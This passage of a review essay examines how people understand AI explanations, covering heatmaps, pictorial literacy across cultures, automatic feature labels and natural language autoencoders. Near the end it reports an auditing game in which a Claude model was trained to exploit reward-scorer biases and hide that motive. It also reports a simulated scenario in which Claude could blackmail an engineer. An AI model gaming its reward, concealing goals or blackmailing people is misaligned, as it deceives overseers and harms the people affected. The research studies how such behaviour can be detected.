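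Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the test's results depend on the task. If a photograph has one prominent object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it, even if the heatmap method does respond to the weights. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the later layers are randomised, strong activations from the earlier layers still influence the output, so a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely. Binder and colleagues also found that meaningless, noisy maps can do well on the test.

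These replies make the test less decisive, but they don't excuse every method that fails it. This matters because such a method can still do well by other measures. Guided Backpropagation came out best on four of the seven mathematical measures that Kares and colleagues used, and people were as satisfied with it as with Grad-CAM. Passing the test isn't enough either. The Grad-CAM maps that Chapagai and colleagues studied changed almost entirely when the researchers randomised the model's final layer, but they were still poor at revealing errors.

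### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Heatmaps did much better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, count this experiment among the few tests with domain experts doing real work.

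The workers with heatmaps scored 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for the others. These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on faultless and defective boards, so approving everything would score 50%. The heatmap group found 93% of the defects, compared with 82% for the others, and took no longer. They also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 86.4%. When lay people did the same task online, heatmaps raised scores by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7-point gain among workers.

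This is a large effect in a realistic setting, but the task suits heatmaps unusually well. The maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one. Workers could then compare the marked spot with the reference picture and see for themselves whether a part was missing or there was just some dust. The experiment shows that heatmaps can help people do a job with an AI, which doesn't require them to understand how it reasons. A plain circle around each suspected defect might have worked as well.

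The AI scored 95.6% by itself, so workers who saw only its quality score would have done better by always following it. Much of the benefit came from workers no longer rejecting its correct answers. Judging from its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards, which is a small sample for judging whether people catch its errors.

Senoner and colleagues then gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lung lesions. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but this time they didn't help the doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct answers (82.1% against 72.4%) and overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Again there were only about five wrong AI answers to overrule. Still, a marked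 spot on an X-ray is harder to check than one on a circuit board, because the doctor has no lesion-free X-ray of the same patient for comparison and must decide what a faint shadow means.

Other medical results are mostly less favourable. According to the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, clinicians generally rate heatmaps well, but the more rigorous studies find less benefit. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons had a diagnostic accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% got worse.

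In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants saw an X-ray, then a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right, they were significantly more accurate after seeing the diagnosis than before any feedback. Because they had also seen the diagnosis by then, this gain can't be credited to the heatmap.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more positive result. Three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% on 912 scans when they were shown heatmaps. But they always read the scans without heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing each scan twice.

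### Drawings instead of colours

If heatmaps fail because they show only where to look, a picture that also shows what is there might do better. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. Given a photograph of a face, the system predicts which muscle movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses heatmaps to locate them. It then extracts lines from those areas, draws about two dozen curved strokes, and adjusts them until another AI model rates the drawing as similar to both the photograph and the predicted expression.

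The researchers tested the drawings on 176 people, who saw each picture for a fraction of a second, usually between a thirtieth and a sixth. Participants chose which of six expressions the picture conveyed and which muscle movements they had seen. Heatmaps did worst. At the shortest duration, people recognised the expression better from the new drawings than from the original photograph, probably because a photograph has too much detail to absorb in that time. With slightly longer exposures, they also recognised more of the relevant muscle movements from the drawings than from any other kind of picture except the photograph.

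The comparison put heatmaps at a disadvantage, because participants saw them as coloured blobs without the photograph. People did better when the heatmap masked the less important parts of the photograph, though they still recognised fewer muscle movements than with the drawings. The test also measured how well a picture communicates an expression, not whether people could predict the model's output on a new face or notice its mistakes. The drawings may also not be faithful to the model's reasoning. The system adjusts each one to fit the predicted expression, so a mistaken prediction of anger may come with an angry-looking drawing. The researchers describe the method as rationalisation and say that it goes beyond the original model's computations.

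For skin lesions, the evidence is only qualitative. Ten lay people looked at photographs overlaid with drawings or heatmaps and talked through whether each lesion might be melanoma, using four standard signs: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a large diameter. Some said the drawings helped them judge the border and symmetry, while the heatmaps were too blurred to show where a lesion ended. One participant mistook the grey shading of a masked photograph for uneven colour in the lesion. Another found the drawings slower to understand than a plain outline. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's diagnoses became more accurate.

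## Are pictures understood by everyone?

Developers who show heatmaps or feature visualizations to lay people often assume that anyone who can see can understand a picture, whatever their language or schooling. If that were true, pictures would be the fairest way to explain an AI model, because nobody would have to translate them. This assumption is much older than AI. Otto Neurath, its best-known advocate, promoted it with bold slogans but applied it more cautiously.

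### Neurath's picture language

Neurath was an Austrian economist and philosopher who founded a museum in Vienna in 1925 to show ordinary people facts about their society, such as how the city spent their taxes. His team designed simple signs for people, goods and industries and combined them into charts, a system they later named Isotype. In *International picture language*, Neurath (1936) describes a traveller who can't read the local language but can follow picture signs to the luggage office or the telephone. He wrote that pictures are "free from the limits of language", and that readers need to know almost nothing about the system's signs or rules.

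The designers did need rules, such as showing a larger quantity with more copies of a sign, never with a bigger sign. If a chart-maker doubles the height of a human figure to represent twice as many people, its area quadruples, and readers can't tell whether to compare heights or areas. They can easily count two figures of the same size.

Otto Neurath called Isotype a "helping language" that could tell a story only alongside words. *Isotype* (Burke, 2009) describes some of the system's limits. The team represented money with a plain disc, so someone who couldn't read German would not have known that one of their charts was about foreign trade. Nobody managed to draw a recognisable sign for a potato. In the 1950s Marie Neurath, who directed the work after Otto's death, went to Western Nigeria to design booklets about education and elections. She threw away her plans as soon as she arrived,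 and later returned with proofs to try out in real situations. Officials credited the booklets with a higher election turnout, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Recognising what a picture shows

The classic evidence that people can recognise pictures without being taught comes from a study of one boy. *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962) describes how his parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They kept picture books away from him, covered the labels on baby food and never named a picture in his hearing. At 19 months he glimpsed a horse on television and shouted "dog", and the researchers began testing him. They showed him 21 pictures, nearly always presenting the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it. Two judges who had not been in the room listened to the tapes and tried to identify each object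 from what he said. They identified the line drawings far more often than chance would explain (p < .01).

The boy had passed billboards and a Japanese print on the wall, so pictures were not completely new to him, but nobody had told him what one meant. One child's case proves that a person can recognise drawings without being taught, though not that everyone can.

Recognition becomes less reliable when the picture looks less like the object. Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2011), in *Thinking for Seeing*, blurred photographs of people and animals and reduced them to patches of pure black and white. They showed ten of these to nine adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people with few pictures of their own, and to eight adults at Stanford University. Participants had to point to the animal's eye or to the person. The Pirahã did this correctly for 87% of the original photographs. The researchers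 then put the original photograph next to each black-and-white version that a participant had failed to recognise. The Stanford participants now found the right spot every time, and the Pirahã 30% of the time.

The groups were tiny and differed in much more than their experience with pictures. But the task is similar to reading many image explanations. LIME, for example, often shows an altered copy of a photograph, and the viewer has to understand that it depicts the same thing as the original. People who recognise everything in the photograph may still miss that connection.

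### Depth, sequence and arrows

Recognising a drawn elephant is different from judging how far away it is. Hochberg and Brooks considered only one earlier study relevant, published by William Hudson in 1960, and they pointed out that it had tested where people thought objects were in space, not whether people recognised them.

Hudson showed people in southern Africa drawings of a hunter with a raised spear, an antelope and an elephant. The elephant was drawn between the hunter and the antelope, but very small to show that it was far away. Some drawings included overlapping hills or the converging edges of a road as further clues to depth. Hudson asked what the hunter was aiming at and which animal was nearer to him. Many people, especially those with little schooling, chose the elephant, apparently because they read the drawing as flat. Deregowski (1972), in *Pictorial Perception and Culture*,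 concluded from this and other experiments in Africa that perceiving pictures requires some form of learning.

Hudson's drawings were a poor basis for strong conclusions because they left out the texture and shading that show depth in a photograph, and a small elephant might be a young one rather than a distant one. The answers also depended on how people understood the questions. In Deregowski's own work in Zambia, some people who had seemed to read Hudson's drawings as flat still built three-dimensional models when he asked them to use sticks to copy a drawing of a framework. In 1974 Gustav Jahoda and Harry McGurk had Scottish and Ghanaian children place model figures on a board to match a picture, and found much better understanding of depth than Hudson's questions had suggested. People do have to learn some of the ways artists show depth with a few lines, but the early studies exaggerated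 how many people see pictures as flat.

AI explanations rarely require the reader to see depth in a picture, but they often put several images side by side. Neil Cohn's *Who Understands Comics?* (2020) reviews research on how people read such sequences. The reader of a comic has to assume that a figure in one panel is the same person as in the previous panel, seen a little later. Children usually start doing this between about ages four and six. In communities with few comics or picture books, some adults describe each panel as a separate scene with different people in it. Cohn argues that people become fluent in picture sequences through exposure, much as they do in a language.

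Arrows are another convention, and they can represent movement, a cause, the next step, or just a place to look. In 2006 Julie Heiser and Barbara Tversky reported that students who saw diagrams of machines without arrows tended to describe the parts and where they were, while students who saw the same diagrams with arrows added described how the machines worked. Arrows can therefore show a process efficiently to people who are used to them. But someone who takes the arrows in a circuit graph to mean "happens later" or "is a kind of", rather than "influences", will misunderstand the diagram.

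### Symbols and graphs

People who design safety signs test them rather than assume their meaning is obvious. Under the American standard, a safety symbol passes if at least 85% of a test group give the correct meaning and no more than 5% make a critical mistake, such as taking a warning for permission. International standards have used a lower pass mark of about two-thirds correct.

Many symbols in professional use fall short of the American standard of 85% comprehension. In a study published in 2001, Ros Dowse and Martina Ehlers tested 23 American pictograms for medicine instructions against 23 they had developed locally for the same instructions. The participants were 46 Xhosa speakers in South Africa with at most seven years of schooling. At a second interview, three weeks after the first, 20 of the local pictograms reached 85%, but only 11 of the American ones did. Most of these messages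 could evidently be put into pictures, but the American designs contained details that these readers either didn't recognise or interpreted differently.

Many people have difficulty with graphs, even in rich countries with near-universal schooling. Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero published a graph literacy test in 2011 and gave it to representative samples in Germany and the United States. Its 13 questions use bar charts, line graphs, pie charts and grids of icons. Some involve reading off a single value, others comparing values or projecting a trend. The average score was around nine in both countries, and about a third of the population had low graph literacy. People need the same skills to read a bar chart of attributions, like the one a lender might send to a refused applicant. They also need to understand negative contributions and a starting point set at an average, which everyday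 charts seldom include.

### Health workers and a jaundice app

The most detailed study of how people outside rich countries read AI explanations took place in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 community health workers for *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*. The workers, all women, have a few weeks of medical training and visit families at home. They had done the job for 14 years on average, and 28 had no more than a high-school education. None used a computer, and most had never heard of AI.

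Each woman used a mock app to photograph a baby doll coloured yellow. The app appeared to diagnose jaundice, a condition that turns a newborn's skin yellow, but it had no AI model and displayed a diagnosis the researchers had chosen beforehand. It also showed simplified versions of two common explanations, LIME and SHAP. The LIME version had the original photograph and a copy in which influential body parts were yellow and the rest grey, with a colour bar running from low to high importance. The SHAP version had the original and three copies covered in yellow and green squares, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. The app arranged these copies by the supposed model's confidence in each diagnosis.

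Only 1 of the 35 women could use the colour bar effectively, far below the 85% that the American standard requires for safety symbols. One saw that the bar was three-quarters yellow and concluded that the baby had jaundice in three parts out of four. Another read "95% confidence" as a body temperature of 95 degrees Fahrenheit. Many read −0.000010 on the number line as 10.

The row of babies was just as confusing. Some women thought the pictures showed several babies, and others thought they showed one baby getting sicker. One told a story in which the baby fell ill, improved with medicine and then relapsed. People read comics this way, and it's a sensible way to read three pictures labelled "moderate", "mild" and "severe". When the researchers made the pictures of less likely diagnoses smaller, several women assumed the smaller images represented younger or older children.

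Their most important mistake was misreading the colours. The yellow areas were supposed to show which parts of the body had influenced the diagnosis, but the women thought they showed which parts had jaundice. One woman took a grey face to mean dark skin, when grey only meant low importance. A participant in the skin-lesion test had misread grey shading in much the same way.

The design probably encouraged this misreading. Okolo and colleagues had replaced the usual red and green because staff at a local organisation warned that red signals danger in Indian health campaigns. They used yellow instead, but yellow is also the colour of jaundice. The areas that influenced the mock model were also places where doctors look for yellow skin, so the same body part could both show a symptom and be a reason for the diagnosis. Pink caused less alarm, but the women still took a darker shade to mean worse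 jaundice.

The study shows that simplified, translated pictures can fail with experienced workers who know the disease well. It can't show that these women read the displays worse than other people would, because it had no comparison group or scored test, and the researchers changed the displays as the interviews went on. Many Germans and Americans might also have struggled with SHAP's number line.

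The women still wanted explanations in the app, partly to learn from them and to persuade parents to see a doctor. Most already trusted the diagnosis, and the pictures reinforced that trust. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of training for Indian health workers, reports that Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) also found in earlier interviews that such workers often considered AI output infallible.

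### Familiar pictures of unfamiliar things

Someone can understand the format of an explanation but know too little about its subject to use it. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested this with 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland. A model had labelled handwritten digits, some in the familiar Arabic numerals and others in the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India. As an explanation, participants saw three similar digits from the model's training data. For example, they might see a scrawled digit that the model called a 3, with three training examples of a 3.

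Participants first saw the standard form of every numeral with its name. They then rated 21 labels in each script, 12 correct and 9 wrong, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). They also rated how helpful the examples were.

| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels judged correct | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels judged wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |
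| Time spent on wrong labels | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The percentages appear to leave out neutral ratings. Ninety-six people judging 12 correct Kannada labels should give 1,152 ratings, but the 90% figure is 988 out of 1,097. Counting the missing ratings as failures lowers it to 86%. If Ford and Keane also left out neutral ratings for the wrong labels, people who gave a non-neutral rating to a wrong Kannada label accepted it more often than they rejected it.

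The participants understood how to compare a digit with three examples, but they didn't know how much a handwritten Kannada numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. An English reader has seen enough handwritten 2s to know that a loop at the bottom doesn't matter, but a beginner in Kannada can't tell whether a similar loop changes the numeral. The participants didn't seem to notice how little the examples helped, since they rated the examples for wrong Kannada labels at least as highly as those for wrong Arabic labels.

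Ford and Keane matched the two sets of digits for visual similarity, but they didn't test anyone who reads Kannada, so some of the difference could come from Kannada numerals being easier to confuse. They also had no group that saw the labels without examples, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the examples helped, did nothing or made people more gullible. Eoin Kenny and colleagues included such a group in an earlier experiment, though only for familiar digits, and found that the examples made people judge the model's errors as less wrong.

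### Whom researchers have tested

Experiments like these are rare outside the West. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies published between 2012 and mid-2022 in which people evaluated AI explanations. Of these, 99 did not report their participants' country or region. Among the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had only participants from Western countries, 9 had only participants from elsewhere, and 11 had both. Fifty-three studies included participants from the United States.

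Peters and Carman then checked how broadly the papers generalised their findings. A study can reasonably test only Americans if its conclusions are only about Americans. But 75 of the 107 papers (70.1%) made at least one claim about users or people in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only Westerners. Papers with such broad claims did not have significantly more diverse samples than the others. Overgeneralising also occurred in 5 of the 9 studies with only non-Western participants.

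The criterion was strict, since a single sentence such as "users prefer short explanations" was enough to count a paper as overgeneralising, even if the rest of it was worded more carefully. But 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%) never acknowledged that culture might affect how people respond to explanations, and one careless sentence can't explain that omission.

It is less clear whether culture makes much difference. Peters and Carman cite psychological research in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, Korea and China more often referred to circumstances and social roles. They suggest that explanations of AI might need to differ in the same way. For example, a learning app could say either that it "thinks" an exercise matches a student's level or that the exercise matched most students at that level. None of the 206 studies in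 the review compared people's responses to these two kinds of explanation. The psychological research is about how people explain human behaviour, and nobody knows whether the difference carries over to software. The review shows that researchers have little evidence about whether the explanations work for most of the world's population.

### Readers who see differently

Most heatmaps show importance by colour alone. LIME usually marks areas that support the model's answer in green and areas that count against it in red, two colours that people with the most common forms of colour blindness confuse. Neurath avoided this problem by requiring that readers be able to understand an Isotype chart from a black-and-white photograph of it. When the signs for hot and cold water could not be red and blue, for example, they had to differ in shape. He also kept to seven basic colours because he thought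 most people were poor at telling fine shades apart.

Changing the colours of a heatmap may not be enough for everyone to understand it. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested three colour schemes on 455 people recruited online, 78 of whom reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Two of the schemes run from blue to red, one through white and the other through grey. The third, Cividis, runs from dark blue to yellow and was designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies. Each participant looked at 16 images with heatmaps and judged whether the model's answer was correct.

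People with and without impairments were equally accurate, but overall accuracy was 51.4%, about the same as guessing. Their equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that they understood the heatmaps equally well.

The participants' ratings were more informative. Those with impairments felt less confident and reported more effort. Labarta and colleagues give the difference in confidence as a rank-biserial correlation of 0.30. This means that if we randomly pair people from the two groups, the person without an impairment will be more confident in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties. The gap was larger with Cividis, the scheme designed for accessibility (73%), than with blue, white and red (65%).

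One possible reason is that Cividis has no neutral colour in the middle. White areas on a blue-white-red map clearly count for little, but Cividis shows the same areas in a mid-grey that viewers may not recognise as zero. Another is that most colour-blind people can tell blue and red apart fairly easily. However, the impairments were self-reported, and 12% of the sample said they were colour-blind, well above the usual rate of around 8% of men and less than 1% of women. Some of these participants may have misreported their eyesight.

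Blind people need pictures in another form, such as raised-line drawings that they can feel. *Pictures for the Blind*, a review of research on these drawings, describes an experiment in which participants felt three drawings and picked out a named object, such as a table. They were right almost 90% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They had more trouble when they had to name a drawing themselves, which suggests that part of the problem was unfamiliarity with such pictures, rather than the sense of touch. A developer could raise the important parts of a heatmap in the same way, but a reader would still have to learn what the height represents.

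### What captions and teaching can fix

Okolo and colleagues' final LIME design was a single picture with circles around the influential body parts and a sentence explaining that these parts had contributed more to the prediction. The health workers looked at the picture but ignored the sentence until the interviewer asked them to read it. A few then came close to the intended meaning, but most still took the circles to mark symptoms. One thought the stomach mattered most because it had the biggest circle. Translation also caused difficulties because the nearest Hindi word for "prediction" also means "prophecy", and one woman concluded that the real diagnosis would come later from a doctor.

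Showing people how two pictures are related may work better than telling them. Yoon and colleagues found that American preschoolers, like the Pirahã adults, struggled to match a photograph with its black-and-white version. Telling the children that both pictures showed the same thing made no difference. The researchers then showed eleven children a "special machine" that seemed to turn the photograph into the black-and-white picture. These children's average score for marking matching parts was 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.33 for an earlier group who had only heard an explanation. An app could do something similar by gradually fading the original photograph into the heatmap. This might stop people from thinking they are looking at two babies, but they would still need to be told what the colours mean.

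How much help a reader needs therefore depends on the kind of picture. Neurath's assumption holds up well for clear photographs of familiar things. When researchers illustrate a feature with the photographs that activate it most, nearly everyone will recognise what they show, and experts and lay people have done about equally well with such pictures. But the photographs still need a caption explaining why they belong together, or a viewer may take them for a story or a set of search results.

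Besides a colour bar, a heatmap should have a caption saying that the colours show what influenced the model, not where the disease or object is, and a worked example in which the two differ. The colours should not resemble anything a reader might be looking for in the image. Readers need some teaching to understand attribution charts and circuit graphs, because the meanings of the bars, signs and arrows are set by convention. Ford and Keane's participants had a different problem, because they could have learned everything about how the model chose its three examples and still not have known whether a squiggle was a Kannada 3.

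## Do plain-English descriptions make a model's internal states readable?

Plain-English descriptions avoid many of the problems people have with colour bars, arrows and rows of pictures. Anyone who reads English can get some meaning from "responds to mentions of France". Since 2023, researchers have had language models write such descriptions automatically, first as short labels for single features and more recently as paragraphs about a whole activation. They have mostly used other AI models to check the descriptions, and only a few small studies have asked people to use them.

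### How software labels a feature

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. Software runs 10 million tokens of text through a model and records where each feature is active. A second language model then reads 40 short excerpts that activated the feature, with the relevant words marked, and describes what they have in common. For excerpts such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the second model wrote that the feature responds to prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often involving a return.

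Next, a language model that sees only this description predicts the feature's activations on new excerpts. This resembles forward simulation, except that an AI makes the predictions instead of a person. In simulation scoring, the AI predicts how strongly each token activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations. In detection scoring, it only decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some words marked and decides whether those words activated the feature.

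Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2. Over 1,000 labels, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's labels were also worse than those written by people. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence. They also found that the neurons had little or none of the causal influence that the labels implied.

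Neurons were hard to label partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues instead labelled features from sparse autoencoders, and these labels scored much higher than those for neurons. By then, an openly available model could write labels about as good as a person's for around $200 per million features. Researchers now also attach labels like these to the boxes in circuit graphs.

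### What a good score shows

A label can score well and still be too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind this procedure, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection of texts contains 100 uses of "stop", 12 of them after "don't" and 8 after "won't". The label "the word stop" covers all 20 activations but wrongly predicts 80 more. The label "stop after don't" makes no false predictions but misses 8 activations. If the test compares activating texts with texts picked at random, few of the random ones will contain "stop", so the broad label will look almost perfect even though it wrongly predicts that the feature responds to "bus stop".

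Scores also depend on how researchers set up the test, which *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) identifies as the main reason scores vary. For example, Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating texts described those texts well but failed on texts with weaker activations. People who studied a vision model's most strongly activating photographs also had difficulty with weaker activations.

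Labels can also score well on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, then extracted features and labelled them. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. A random network still passes along some information about which word it received, so a sparse autoencoder can find features that respond to single words, which are easy to describe. The labels for these features may be accurate, but they don't show what the model has learned.

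Most labels also leave out how a feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "cat" and "kitten" and, when researchers turn it up, makes the model more likely to output "cute" and "lovely". The input and output descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. A reader who knows only that a feature responds to cats therefore can't safely predict how removing it would change the model.

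When researchers do involve people, they usually ask them whether a label fits. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels against 700 excerpts, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the activation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean that both put the labels in the same order. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), crowd workers judged whether labels for units in a vision model matched the ten images that most activated each unit, and on average they agreed with the labels. In both tests, people found many labels reasonable when they could see the evidence, which is easier than predicting a feature's activation from the label alone.

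### Five doctors and thirty passages

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked people to make such predictions. The researchers, from the French health-technology company Doctolib, studied a search system that finds medical passages relevant to a question. A sparse autoencoder turned each question and passage into a short list of active features, and a language model labelled the features.

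Five medical experts then read the labels of 30 features along with 30 passages, half of which activated the feature being tested. They rated how likely each activation was from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes"). The average of the five ratings was right for 27 of the 30 passages, with three missed activations and no false alarms. Guessing would get about 15 right. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activations.

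This is one of the few direct demonstrations that people outside interpretability research can use automatic labels, but it probably overstates how well they can do so in general. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores. On a broader set of features, an AI model's predictions from the labels correlated with the truth at only 0.44, and at between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections of medical texts. These correlations may be low because the AI was worse than the doctors at using the labels, but nobody tested the doctors on ordinary labels.

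Pooling the answers also makes accuracy look higher than a single reader's. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. The paper doesn't report how well each doctor did alone. The pooled accuracy is also uncertain because there were only 30 passages, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%.

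The doctors may well have been lay people in machine learning, but their medical knowledge probably helped. In one example from the same paper, a feature labelled "kidney stones" is active on a passage that begins with "Urolithiasis", which a doctor would know means kidney stones but many patients wouldn't.

In another example, the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activates a feature labelled "pandemic impact", although the question has nothing to do with a pandemic. A reader who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the system had connected kidney stones with a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of diseases more generally, and the texts used to label it may just have been about pandemics.

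### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Labels describe features one at a time, and someone still has to work out what a set of active features means together. *Natural language autoencoders*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, instead produce a paragraph about a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer V, takes an activation *h* and writes a text *z*. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

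*z* = V(*h*), *ĥ* = R(*z*).

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

If an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor returned (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which software repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce the distance. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses whole words, which can't be adjusted slightly, so it learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several texts about the same activation, each text earns a reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and training makes texts like the higher-reward ones more likely.

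The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.40 and the autoencoder an error of 0.12, the FVE would be 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

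These equations don't require readable English. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. So they first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to read a text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to this style during the main training. The descriptions read like commentary on a mind's thoughts partly because the researchers asked for that kind of commentary at the start.

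### Evidence that the text is informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, before the model had written anything, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the text to make it about a mouse, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and used "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the new lines were garbled, but the text had described something that influenced the output.

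The method has also led researchers to faulty training data they hadn't known about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbalizer's text kept mentioning Russian well before the model replied, and before the question contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

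The best-known test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the automatic system that scores its answers, such as by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing this. An auditor won if it discovered this motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new method won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without the method won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

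That is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The auditor was also an AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model graded its reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the text mainly helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that described the biases, the text didn't help. The layer mattered too, because the text from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned the motive.

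Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions contain information a model can't report when asked. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the documents themselves for almost all of 32 question wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a more capable model can get this information without the descriptions.

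### Invented details

The verbalizer's descriptions can also include details that aren't in the input. In the rabbit example, the description quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that isn't in the prompt. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that false claims about the input are common. They found that during further training, reconstruction improved, but false claims did not decrease and the quality of the writing got worse.

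Most of the false claims were related to the subject. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the texts for neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise people to read for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method. This advice is sensible but hard for a lay reader to follow, because they might treat an exact quotation as better evidence than a vague theme.

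Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewards true claims about the input and penalises false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. They also found that longer training can make the text less useful. On mathematics problems, for example, the text mentioned a plausible solution method more often at first and then less often, while reconstruction continued to improve.

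All these checks concern the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model was thinking are much harder to check. In a simulated scenario where Claude could blackmail an engineer, one text read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims by rewriting prompts to look more realistic, and mentions of testing in the texts then fell or stayed equally frequent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply that the same would happen if the activation merely reflected that a prompt looked artificial. The experiment shows that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

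### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right meaning

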